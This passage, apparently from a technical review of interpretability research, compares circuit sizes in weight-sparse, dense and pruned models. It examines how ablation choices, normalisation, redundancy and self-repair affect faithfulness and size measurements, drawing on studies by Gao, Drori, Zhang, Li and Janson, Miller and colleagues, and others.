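In one experiment, Yan and colleagues did test a unit in the original weights. They used the unit's inputs to design a small change to W that would favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The change raised the logit difference by 0.22, from 3.26, and had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. A change based on a randomly chosen unit was less precise. This suggests that the unit corresponds to something real in the original model, though they chose it by screening eight prompts. Similar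 tests on whole circuits would be a good answer to the objection.

Arora and colleagues avoid reconstruction error because their circuits are made of neurons, which are parts of the original model. This is the strongest reason to prefer their approach, even where features or factors give circuits of similar size.

Another difficulty is that freedom to choose units makes it possible to report a one-node circuit for almost any task. One could define a unit as the exact combination of activations that determines the answer. The circuit would then be small because the unit's definition contained all the complexity. The studies here limit this freedom by fixing their units before selecting a circuit for any task. Even so, circuit sizes in new units are comparable between models only if the same method produced the units for both.

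### Attribution and optimised masks

A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suggested that pruning can exploit cancellation. The commenter also suspected that recent work on neurons had a similar problem, but had not verified this. The commenter didn't name a study, but the paper by Arora and colleagues is an obvious candidate.

How a study chooses its nodes makes a difference here:

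| Study | Nodes | How the study chooses a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons, attention channels, reads and writes | Mask optimised for task loss |
| Drori | The same kinds of nodes | Mask optimised for task loss |
| Marks and colleagues | Autoencoder features and errors | Attribution above a threshold |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Highest attribution |
| Yan and colleagues | Units between sparse factors | Highest positive attribution |

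Attribution scores come from the intact model, so they can't be tuned to a particular combination of ablations as an optimised mask can. Researchers can still pick the attribution method and circuit size that give the best results, but they are choosing from a few options rather than an enormous number of possible masks. The suspicion therefore applies less strongly to all the dense results in this section than to the pruned circuits.

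The problem could still arise when units are chosen by attribution. The method of Yan and colleagues gives no credit for contributions that oppose the right answer, so units that mainly oppose it tend to stay outside the circuit, and ablating them can push F above 1. Cancellation could also occur by chance among the thousands of nodes that any of these methods ablate. A simple check would be to run the nonsense pronoun task with neurons chosen by attribution.

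The difference in method also prevents a direct comparison of sizes. The neuron circuits might shrink considerably under the search that Gao and colleagues use, though they might also become less faithful. To find out whether new units would reduce the 16-fold difference, researchers would have to rewrite both the dense and sparse models from that experiment in such units and search them on the same 20 tasks. They would need to include the sparse model because better units might shrink its circuits too.

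## What circuit size counts

Weight-sparse training limits connections directly, so part of any drop in a circuit's edge count comes from the training rule. Counting nodes avoids this problem, but some of the nodes in a dense model depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Nobody has separated these effects in the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues report. A study of pruned image models found that the number of edges can fall sharply while the number of nodes hardly changes.

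### Fewer edges without fewer nodes

If 100 nodes feed another 100 nodes in a dense layer, they share 10,000 edges. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero, in random places, the same nodes share about 100. For two groups of a and b nodes,

edges = a × b × share of the weights between them that are nonzero

A 16-fold drop in edges can therefore come about in several ways:

| | Nodes in each group | Share of weights that are nonzero | Edges |
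|---|---|---|---|
| Dense circuit | 100 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Same nodes, fewer connections | 100 | 6.25% | 625 |
| Fewer nodes, all connected | 25 | 100% | 625 |
| Some of each | 50 | 25% | 625 |

But if the number of nodes stays at 100, the model still spreads the task over as many parts as before.

The search keeps nodes that work together, so real circuits aren't random. The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes, and its layout allows 15 weights between them, eight in the MLP layer and seven in the attention head. Nine of the 15 are nonzero, so the same 12 nodes in a dense model would have 15 edges instead of 9. Missing connections explain very little of this circuit's small size. They could explain much more in a typical circuit, which has hundreds or thousands of edges.

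Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, and his sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the pronoun and two-name tasks. This suggests that missing connections don't fully explain the advantage of sparse models. However, he used zero ablation and let the normalisation step amplify the surviving nodes, and either choice could have affected the two kinds of model differently.

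Node counts for the original experiment would help. They should be easy to get, because the search penalises nodes and only afterwards counts the edges between them. Gao and colleagues have released the pruned circuits for their sparse models, but someone would have to prune the dense model again. Node counts also depend on conventions. For example, a query channel is useful only with its matching key channel, yet the two count as separate nodes. Gao and colleagues write that they should have given each such pair a single mask.

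### Channels depend on the choice of axes

The residual stream causes a more serious problem for node counts. Suppose it has four channels. One layer writes a signal of strength 2 to the first channel, and a later neuron reads that channel with a weight of 3, so it receives an input of 6. The second channel carries an unrelated signal of strength 4, which the neuron reads with a weight of 0.

We can rotate the stream so that each signal spreads evenly over all four channels. The first signal then adds 1 to every channel. The second adds 2 to channels 1 and 2 and subtracts 2 from channels 3 and 4. If we rotate the neuron's weights to match, all four become 1.5.

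| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before rotation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron's weights before rotation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stream after rotation | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron's weights after rotation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The neuron now receives 1.5 × (3 + 3 − 1 − 1) = 6, as before, and the two versions agree on every other input. But the circuit needs all four channels instead of one, because the unrelated signal cancels only when all four are present. If we kept only channel 1 and fixed the others at their mean of zero, the neuron would receive 4.5 when the unrelated signal is present and 1.5 when it is absent.

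The weights that write to a transformer's stream and read from it can absorb such a rotation, but the normalisation step must also allow it. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the stream's values by their root mean square, which a rotation leaves unchanged. If the model then multiplies each channel by a learned scale, we first have to move those scales into the next layer's weights. Layer normalisation also subtracts the average over the channels, so we first have to build that subtraction into the weights that write to the stream.

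The query and key nodes in a GPT-2-style attention head are just as arbitrary. Rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change the head's output, because the head uses only their dot products. MLP neurons aren't arbitrary in this way, because mixing them before their nonlinear function would change the result.

Any operation that treats channels individually breaks the rotation symmetry, and the sparse models do this in two ways. They keep only the largest quarter of the values wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and a rotation changes which values are largest. Their weights must also be mostly zero, and rotating a sparse matrix generally makes many of its zeros nonzero. Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm to preserve the special meaning of zero in the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so it would turn 4, 0, 0, 0 into 3, −1, −1, −1 before rescaling.

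Training a sparse model to use few connections encourages it to align its signals with individual channels. Ordinary dense training encourages this much less, so pruning both models by channel puts the dense model at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage in the main experiment depends partly on whether the dense model had the same limit on its activations as the sparse model.

One could search for the rotation of the dense model that gives the smallest circuits over all 20 tasks, but this probably wouldn't remove the whole gap. A rotation of 2,048 channels provides only 2,048 separate axes, so if the model stores more features than that in superposition, some features will remain spread across multiple axes under any rotation. Allowing a different rotation for each task would make the circuits smaller, but it would also create many more ways to find a small circuit by chance.

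### Weights that do almost nothing

A dense edge count also includes weights that have no useful role. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic, tried to measure how common such connections are. They used virtual weights, which describe the effect that one unit has on another through the residual stream:

virtual weight = sum over channels of (what the first unit writes × what the second unit reads)

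Rotating the stream leaves this sum unchanged, so virtual weights don't depend on the choice of channels. In the four-channel example, a unit that writes 1 to the first channel has a virtual weight of 3 to the neuron. After the rotation it writes 0.5 to each channel, and the virtual weight is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5, which is still 3.

Their model is a one-layer transformer with 256 residual channels and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, keeping an error term for whatever the transcoder missed. They then wrote out the virtual weights between the model's tokens, positions, features and output logits, which expanded 2.9 million ordinary weights into about 331 million virtual ones.

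The patterns for 4,096 tokens can't all be perpendicular in 256 channels, so even unrelated tokens have nonzero virtual weights between them. Turner and colleagues call virtual weights "interference weights" when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this weight, and whenever it does affect the prediction, it increases the loss.

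A virtual weight can thus be large and have very little effect. To measure the effect, they estimated how much removing each weight would change the output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Var(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the logits, and Var is their variance when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. If a weight raises one token's logit by 1, the variance is 0.25 when that token has a probability of 50%. It is about 0.0001 when the probability is 0.01%, which reflects how little the prediction changes when the weight raises the logit of such an unlikely token.

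Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Ranking the weights by absolute value worked far worse, so a dense edge count can't be corrected by ignoring small weights.

This is a good reason to distrust a count of every nonzero weight. If someone could remove 70% of the edges in a dense circuit without harm, while every edge in the sparse circuit mattered, a ratio of 16 would fall to about 5. That is only an illustration, because sparse circuits also contain edges that don't matter, and because Gao and colleagues count ordinary weights as edges, whereas a virtual weight is a sum of products of ordinary weights. Turner and colleagues point out that removing a virtual weight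 doesn't correspond to any change in the original parameters.

The same results are evidence against a dense model being simple once the interference is removed. Thirty percent of 331 million is still about 100 million weights, roughly 34 times as many as the transformer has. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half lowered the loss on average, though the most helpful 2.4% or so might provide 90% of the benefit. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for this model, since a model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another.

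### Circuit size in pruned image models

In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) counted weights and nodes separately. The study uses a set of tests called IMPACT to examine post-training pruning in vision transformers. Its main model, DeiT-III, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. After removing 70% or 90% of the weights, Zhang trained each pruned model for two more passes through the training images, keeping the removed weights at zero. Some models were trained on the correct labels, and others were trained to match the dense model's predictions, which is called distillation.

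For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit that decides whether an image belongs to the class. The method is similar to that of Gao and colleagues, with a learned mask and mean ablation. The model has 74,160 nodes, and most are single channels or neurons. The queries of a whole attention head count as one node, as do its keys and its values. The mask minimises

loss against the full model's decision + λ × (expected number of nodes kept)

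A circuit has to reproduce the model's own decision, even when the model is wrong. If the model mistakes a wolf for a husky, the circuit has to make the same mistake.

Zhang also limited how much normalisation can amplify the surviving nodes. A clamp makes each normalisation step divide by the full model's divisor or the current one, whichever is larger. If the full model divides by 20 and pruning would reduce this to 4, the step still divides by 20. If ablation enlarges the stream and raises the divisor to 30, the step divides by 30. Always using the full model's divisor made training unstable, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes.

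To compare circuits that are equally faithful to their models, Zhang matched them on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the test set has 50 images of a class and 50 others. A good model assigns 50 of the 100 images to the class, and a heavily pruned one assigns 30. If each circuit assigns as many images to the class as its model does, chance agreement is 50% for the good model and 58% for the pruned one. A circuit that agrees with its model on 85% of images then has a κ of 0.70 in the good model and 0.64 in the pruned one. Matching circuits on raw agreement would therefore overstate how well the second circuit matches its model. For each class, Zhang set the target at the lowest κ that any model's trained circuit reached, then trimmed every model's circuit to the smallest size that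 still reached that target.

The last control is for the recovery training, which could change a model even without pruning. Zhang gave the dense model the same two passes on the labels and compared its circuits too. The study also measured how well single neurons in the last layer distinguish a class. In DeiT-III, the recovery training changed this measure much more than pruning did. Without the control, that change would have looked like an effect of sparsity.

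The dense model's circuits contain 15.0% of its nodes, or about 11,100. The pruned models' circuits are slightly larger:

| Weights removed | Recovery training | Extra nodes, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Distillation | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.78 |
| 70% | Labels | 0.75 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 90% | Distillation | 0.84 | 0.36 to 1.31 |
| 90% | Labels | 0.72 | 0.23 to 1.19 |

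The extra training doesn't explain the whole difference. In a separate comparison, circuits from the 70% model trained on labels were 0.58 points larger than those from the dense model with the same extra training.

Measured by number of weights, the circuits shrink by a factor of about 3 when 70% of the model's weights are pruned and about 9 when 90% are. Removing the same percentages at random would shrink them slightly more, by factors of 3.3 and 10. Counting weights alone would therefore make the circuits look far simpler after pruning, even though they use about as many nodes as before.

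The finding that pruned circuits are no smaller than dense ones is more reliable than the finding that they are larger. The increase of 0.57 to 0.84 points is only about 4–6% of the dense circuit's size, and the trimming method affects size more. When Zhang retrained the masks with twice the penalty per node instead of trimming them, circuits in both dense and pruned models reached the same κ with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes, and the differences between models stayed similar.

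Counting only attention heads and MLP neurons, which don't depend on the choice of axes, gives the same result. The dense circuits contain 7.3% of these units, and the pruned circuits contain 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. Pruned circuits were also larger on average in a second vision model, DeiT-B, but that comparison covered only 20 classes, and two of the four intervals included zero.

### Five choices that change the answer

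The comparison between dense and pruned models depends on how the search works. Zhang identifies five choices that can create or hide a difference between them. Some of these choices affect the shared core, the set of nodes that appear in the circuits for at least 90% of classes.

| Choice | Zhang's method | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training images | Shuffled once | All images of the class first | Circuits in the distilled 90% model are 6.1 points larger than dense ones, instead of 1.46 |
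| What the circuit has to do | Separate one class from the rest | Predict all 1,000 classes | The shared core grows from 11.9% of nodes in the dense model to 25.0% at 90% sparsity, instead of from 2.66% to 3.11% |
| Target | The model's own decisions | The correct labels | Circuits can learn rules that the model doesn't use |
| Normalisation | Clamped | Free to rescale | A few nodes can stand in for many |
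| Measure of agreement | Cohen's kappa | Raw agreement | Circuits in the distilled 90% model appear to have 14.2% of nodes, instead of 15.9% |

In an image version of Drori's nonsense task, Zhang trained circuits to respond to images of an unrelated class as if they belonged to the target class. These circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19.0% of the dense model's nodes. Circuits trained on random labels, which have no rule to learn, stayed near 50%. Gao and colleagues also optimise their circuits for correct answers, so the same problem could affect their circuit sizes.

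The size result depends on normalisation. Without the clamp, circuits in the distilled models were 0.18 points smaller than dense ones at 70% sparsity and 2.32 points smaller at 90%, though both intervals include zero. Gao and colleagues describe no comparable limit in their pruning algorithm. It is hard to predict which kind of model the lack of a limit favours. When Zhang froze the normalisation in circuits trained on labels, the dense ones lost the most accuracy, 22.6 points compared with 11.3 at 90% sparsity, which suggests that free rescaling makes dense circuits look too small. But when Zhang removed the clamp from circuits trained with it, the pruned ones looked smaller.

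An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, shows how much such choices can matter. It reported that circuits in a 70% pruned model had 2.5 times fewer edges than those in the dense model, but many more nodes. Most of the increase in nodes disappears in the later version.

| March 2026 version | Dense | 10% of weights removed | 70% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the circuit, as a share of the dense model's edges | 32.4% | 34.2% | 12.9% |
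| Share of nodes in the circuit | 29.0% | 36.4% | 41.6% |

Zhang warned in March that the drop in edges partly reflected how few edges the pruned model had. Zhang also suggested, based on a 12.6-point increase in nodes, that pruning forces a model to spread its computation over more parts. But more than half of that increase appeared when only 10% of the weights had been removed, which is hard to attribute to a shortage of connections. The March version didn't use the clamp, include a dense model with the same extra training, or match circuits on κ. In the later version, which added these controls, the increase at 70% pruning was less than one point. Zhang also tested the suggestion directly in that version and found that eight neurons in an early layer could identify a class almost as well after 70% pruning as before. In both versions, edges fell after pruning but nodes didn't.

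### Pruning a finished model is different

None of this refutes the finding for models trained with sparse weights. Wanda removes the weights that seem to contribute least to a finished model, in order to change what it has learned as little as possible. The short recovery training can't move connections, because the removed weights stay at zero. In weight-sparse training, zeroed weights can return, so the model can learn its computations and connections together. It is also under pressure to use fewer nodes for each concept. Zhang likewise notes that models trained sparse from the start may develop different representations.

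The models also differ greatly in sparsity. A neuron in DeiT-III reads from 768 channels, so even after 90% pruning it has about 77 inputs on average, far too many to push it towards a single concept. The sparsest language models keep 1 weight in 1,000. Zhang's pruned models are also the same width as the original, so they lack the benefit Gao and colleagues got from widening theirs. Recognising an animal in a photograph may also need a larger circuit than choosing a quotation mark.

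The study does provide evidence against pruning a trained model as a way to get small circuits that takes less compute. Under Zhang's protocol, deleting most of a trained image model's weights leaves at least as many nodes for a person to understand.

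## What mean ablation tests in a dense network

A search that fixes most of a network at its mean activations keeps the nodes that the task needs under those conditions, and some of them may be needed only to compensate for the ablation. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from ablating a component, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and only this harm reflects what the component normally contributes. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or create a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

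Dense models are probably more vulnerable to spoofing than sparse ones, because superposition makes each node help represent many features. Suppose neuron A in a dense model responds to opening quotes and to code comments, while neuron B responds only to code comments. A later component detects quotes by subtracting B from A. If B's activation averages 2 on comments and is 0 elsewhere, and a tenth of all text is comments, B's mean is 0.2.

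| Current text | A | B | A − B | A − B with B fixed at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening quote | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Comment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

If none of the task's prompts contain a comment, A passes the test without B and looks like a quote detector, though it isn't one in the full model. If some prompts do contain comments, the search also has to keep B, which adds a node to the circuit that carries no information about quotes. Ablating A to test whether it is necessary would also disrupt anything else in the model that depends on recognising comments.

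A sparse model with a separate neuron for quotes would avoid these problems. But Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models still spread some concepts across nodes that also have other functions, though much less than dense models do.

### How far the scores of published circuits move

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* provides the main evidence that ablation results in dense models depend on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested three circuits that other researchers had found by hand, and studied the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small most closely. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they mean-ablated whole heads outside the circuit, and heads inside it at the token positions where the circuit doesn't use them.

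| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower |
| Ignore token positions when choosing what to ablate | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

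The first change poses a problem for the original result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, so ablating edges at the specified positions is the test that best matches their hypothesis, and the circuit scores higher than the full model on that test.

Scores also varied widely between prompts under any one method. The middle half could span about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by a small number can produce such extremes. If the right name leads by only 0.01 in the full model's output on some prompt and by 2 in the circuit's, the score is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

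The second circuit that Miller and colleagues tested completes the documentation of a Python function in a small attention-only model. When they ablated edges, it did significantly better with mean ablation than with activations from another prompt. The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the dense model Pythia-2.8B. With everything mean-ablated, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%. This is a clear case of spoofing, since the replacements carried the wrong athlete's sport into the model. Miller and colleagues say this doesn't refute the original study, because its researchers were trying to locate the recall of facts and did not claim to have found the whole circuit.

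The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In its transformer, one edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resample ablation leaves it intact, so the circuit can omit the edge. Three search algorithms that used resample ablation had seemed to make errors on these models. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

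They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task, so the prompts alone don't determine a circuit. The same is true in Drori's sparse models, where the pronoun circuit needed about ten times as many nodes under mean ablation as under zero ablation. The retested circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so we can't tell from them whether scores for circuits of single channels and neurons would change more in dense models than in sparse ones.

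### One circuit with scores of 0.75 and 0.90

Some of this variation comes from the baseline, because F subtracts the score of an empty circuit, and each ablation method produces a different empty circuit. Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4, and a circuit reaches 3.2 under two methods. Its F will still differ between them if their empty circuits have different scores.

| Replacement for ablated nodes | Empty circuit | Circuit | Full model | F |
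|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the task's prompts | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75 |
| Value on a paired prompt with the opposite answer | −4 | 3.2 | 4 | 7.2 / 8 = 0.90 |

When every node is set to its mean, the model gives the same output for every prompt. That output scores 0.8 in this example because it favours the answer that is right more often. When every node takes its value from the paired prompt, the model answers the paired prompt, so it prefers the wrong answer by 4. The circuit scores 0.8 less than the full model in both rows, but this shortfall is a smaller share of the distance between the baseline and the full model when the baseline is lower. The score that Miller and colleagues use for the Mary-and-John task doesn't subtract a baseline, and would be 80% in both cases.

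The fixed loss target that Gao and colleagues use avoids the baseline but not the choice of replacement value, which affects the loss directly.

### Averages over pretraining data and over task data

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over the task's prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 inside lists and 0 elsewhere, and 1% of the pretraining text is inside lists. In a task where the answer always comes inside a list, the neuron's mean at that point is 5, so the circuit gets the context without including the neuron. If the ablation uses the mean over the pretraining data instead, which is 0.05, a circuit that depends on the context must include the neuron.

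The pretraining mean is therefore the more demanding choice, and it suits explaining a behaviour from start to finish. But it also moves the ablated nodes further from the values they take on the task. If a dense model represents the context with hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little, the search may have to restore many of them before the rest of the model works normally. Some of the extra nodes would belong to a full explanation of the behaviour and others would only undo damage from the ablation, but a node count includes both without distinguishing them.

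The term "mean ablation" doesn't always refer to the same method. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" for making a head attend equally to every position up to the current one, so the head can still copy information from those positions.

### Why Gao and colleagues prefer means to patching

Gao and colleagues found activation patching too easy a test, because it preserves whatever information the paired prompts share. In the `set_or_string` task, the shared information includes the variable name, which mean ablation removes by replacing activations with their mean over the pretraining data.

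The circuit they describe for a version of this task where the variable is always called `current` shows how much a patched circuit could omit. The code sets `current` to a set or an empty string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the variable appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and key to find that token, then copies the type to the end of the prompt. The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels.

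Because only the type differs between the paired prompts, patching would preserve the copied name, the query and the key, and the layer 6 head would still attend to the right token. A circuit could therefore pass with just the nodes that carry the type, omitting those the model uses to find it. A mean over the task's prompts could have the same weakness if it were taken separately at each position, because every prompt uses the same name.

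Li and Janson see an advantage in the same overlap between prompts. When two prompts share most of their tokens, the patched activations fit well with the rest of the network, which reduces spoofing. They also accept Gao and colleagues' objection that patching can reveal useful information about the input. Both points are right, so the ideal replacement would reveal nothing about the prompt and disturb the remaining nodes as little as possible.

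### Replacing a node with the best constant

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's attempt at such a replacement. Instead of zero or the mean, they fix a component at the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component fixed at a, normal output)

Here L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. Li and Janson start from the task mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any of them. It also does no more harm than any other replacement that ignores the prompt, because such a replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice can't do better on average than the best constant.

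They compared the methods by ablating attention heads and MLP layers one at a time in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task.

| Method | Harm from optimal ablation as a share of the harm from this method (median) | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Value on another prompt from the task | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33% | 0.83 |
| Patching from the same sentence with other names | 89% | 1 |
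| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For the typical component, optimal ablation did a third as much harm as mean ablation. Neither constant contains information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the other two thirds to spoofing. This is the most direct estimate of how much mean ablation can misstate the importance of a component in a dense model, but it comes from one small model, one task and coarse components. Li and Janson also took the mean over task data, while Gao and colleagues use the mean over pretraining data, which could be further from the best constant.

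Li and Janson also found a gap between mean and optimal ablation when they ablated everything outside a circuit. With 1,000 edges kept, circuits found with optimal ablation had 62% less loss than those found with mean ablation, 88% less than those found with values from other prompts, and 32% less than those found with patching. Mean ablation would therefore need a larger circuit to reach the same loss, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' argument that mean ablation errs towards larger circuits.

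If spoofing is worse in dense models, the measured 16-fold difference in circuit size is larger than the true difference. Repeating the original search in both the sparse and the dense model, with optimal constants instead of means, would show by how much.

Optimal ablation trains a constant for each ablated node, which gives the search more numbers to tune. In a model with tens of thousands of nodes, these constants could push the surviving neurons into a range where they do something new. Li and Janson limit this risk by rewarding agreement with the full model's output. A search that rewarded only correct answers would lack that protection.

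However, their results for hand-made circuits are encouraging. Under optimal ablation, the best automatic circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-made Mary-and-John circuit. Under the other methods, automatic circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less loss than the hand-made one. Wang and colleagues built that circuit from a detailed study of what each head does, so a test on which it scores close to the best possible is more believable than one on which it scores poorly. This assumes the hand-made circuit is roughly right, which the scores reported by Miller and colleagues leave in some doubt.

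### Spare parts and self-repair

Redundancy affects the test of necessity. Suppose a dense model has two components, A and B, that both encode the type of an opening quote, and a later layer needs only one of them.

| Components left working | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

A alone is a sufficient circuit, with an F of 1, but ablating only A changes nothing, so A appears unnecessary. The same is true of B. Only the pair is both sufficient and necessary, but a search for the fewest nodes will never return it, because dropping either component makes the circuit smaller without lowering F.

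If a sufficient circuit fails the necessity test, the model may use that circuit but have a backup elsewhere, or the circuit may be an accidental solution that the model never uses. Ablating the circuit can't distinguish these cases. To do that, one would have to search the rest of the network for a second circuit and then ablate both.

Real models complicate this further, because a spare component may do little until another fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when a language model is recalling facts, removing one attention layer makes another increase its effect. This extends Wang and colleagues' earlier finding of backup heads in GPT-2 small. It is also unclear whether to credit a behaviour to the layer that normally produces it or to those that take over. The compensation is surprising because no one removes layers from a model in ordinary use, so capacity kept for that purpose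 seems wasted.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for every attention head in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training text. The study compared each head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the logits, with the change in the logits after resample ablation. For example, if a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.3, the other components have made up 0.7. To avoid measuring noise, the study looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, other components restored some of the lost effect, though ablation still left a small but noticeable difference.

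A necessity test on a dense model therefore tends to understate how much late attention heads contribute. Neither study covers weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues found that removing their circuits severely harmed performance, which suggests that those models rarely have components that can fully replace the removed ones, but other components could still have partly compensated.

### Components that every task needs

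A circuit can also pass the necessity test for reasons that have little to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, tests whether circuits in dense models are consistent (the same parts matter for different examples of a task) and specific (those parts matter more for that task than for others). The first version, from May 2026, covers seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The six tasks are addition, true-or-false expressions, the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

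For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the circuit consists of a fixed percentage of the model's attention heads and MLP layers, chosen for having the highest attribution scores. The shared set consists of components that appear in nearly all of a task's circuits. Reuse is the average fraction of a prompt's circuit that belongs to this set, so a circuit with 12 of its 24 components in the set counts as 50%. When circuits contained the top 10% of components and the shared set included only those that appeared for at least 97% of prompts, reuse was mostly between 40% and 70%.

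They then ablated the shared set and compared the damage with that from removing equally many randomly chosen heads and MLP layers:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the shared set) / normal accuracy

Near the end of training, OLMo-2-1B answered about 95% of the colour questions correctly. Removing the shared set lowered this to 0%, but removing a random set as a control lowered it to 30%. Random removal therefore caused roughly two thirds as much damage, and the necessity is about 0.32. On addition, necessity in the larger models was between 0.8 and 1.0 for circuits with at least 10% of the components.

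These circuits were consistent and, for most tasks, necessary, but they weren't specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 99%, and removing another task's circuit lowered it by 99% on average. On the harder science questions, the drops were 41% and 40%, respectively. The Gemma models were a partial exception. In one of them, removing the colour task's own circuit lowered accuracy on the colour questions by 68%, while removing another task's circuit lowered it by 42%.

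Overlap between circuits explains most of the damage to unrelated tasks. Circuits for two tasks typically shared between 46% and 89% of their combined components, whereas two random sets of the same size would share about 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, a later version of the study found 17 components common to all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. Removing an MLP layer removes thousands of neurons and every feature they carry, so we should expect unrelated tasks to suffer.

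### Neurons are specific but vary between prompts

The later version repeats the tests on single MLP neurons in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. It also repeats them under mean ablation, since the main experiments use zero ablation. The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing another task's. These are averages for the top 10% of units, with a shared set of those that appear for at least half of the prompts:

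| Units | Ablation | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Zero | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | Mean | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Neurons | Zero | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Mean | 0.49 | 36.1 |

The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference in Li and Subramani's experiments, unlike in those of Miller and colleagues. For heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. A likely reason is that Li and Subramani ablated only the circuit, leaving about 90% of the components untouched. A sufficiency test ablates everything outside the circuit, so far more of the network depends on the replacement values. Necessity results in dense models may therefore be more robust than sufficiency results, provided that researchers include a random control and allow for self-repair.

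Using neurons solves the specificity problem but reduces consistency. In Gemma-2-2B, reuse was at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP layers, but averaged 9.4% for neurons and 17.3% for features from sparse autoencoders, which were about as specific as neurons. On the Mary-and-John task, removing the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

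Low reuse of neurons across prompts affects the comparison with sparse models because Gao and colleagues use a single mask for all of a task's prompts. If each prompt in a dense model needs 100 neurons, and only 10 of them are common to all prompts, a mask that covers 20 prompts could need as many as 10 + 20 × 90 = 1,810 neurons. The evidence for low reuse comes from attribution scores, and optimising the mask might produce a smaller set that works for every prompt. But if prompts really do use mostly different neurons, a dense model's circuit for a whole task can be very large even when the computation on each prompt is small.

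## Whether a sparse model's circuits match those of a dense model

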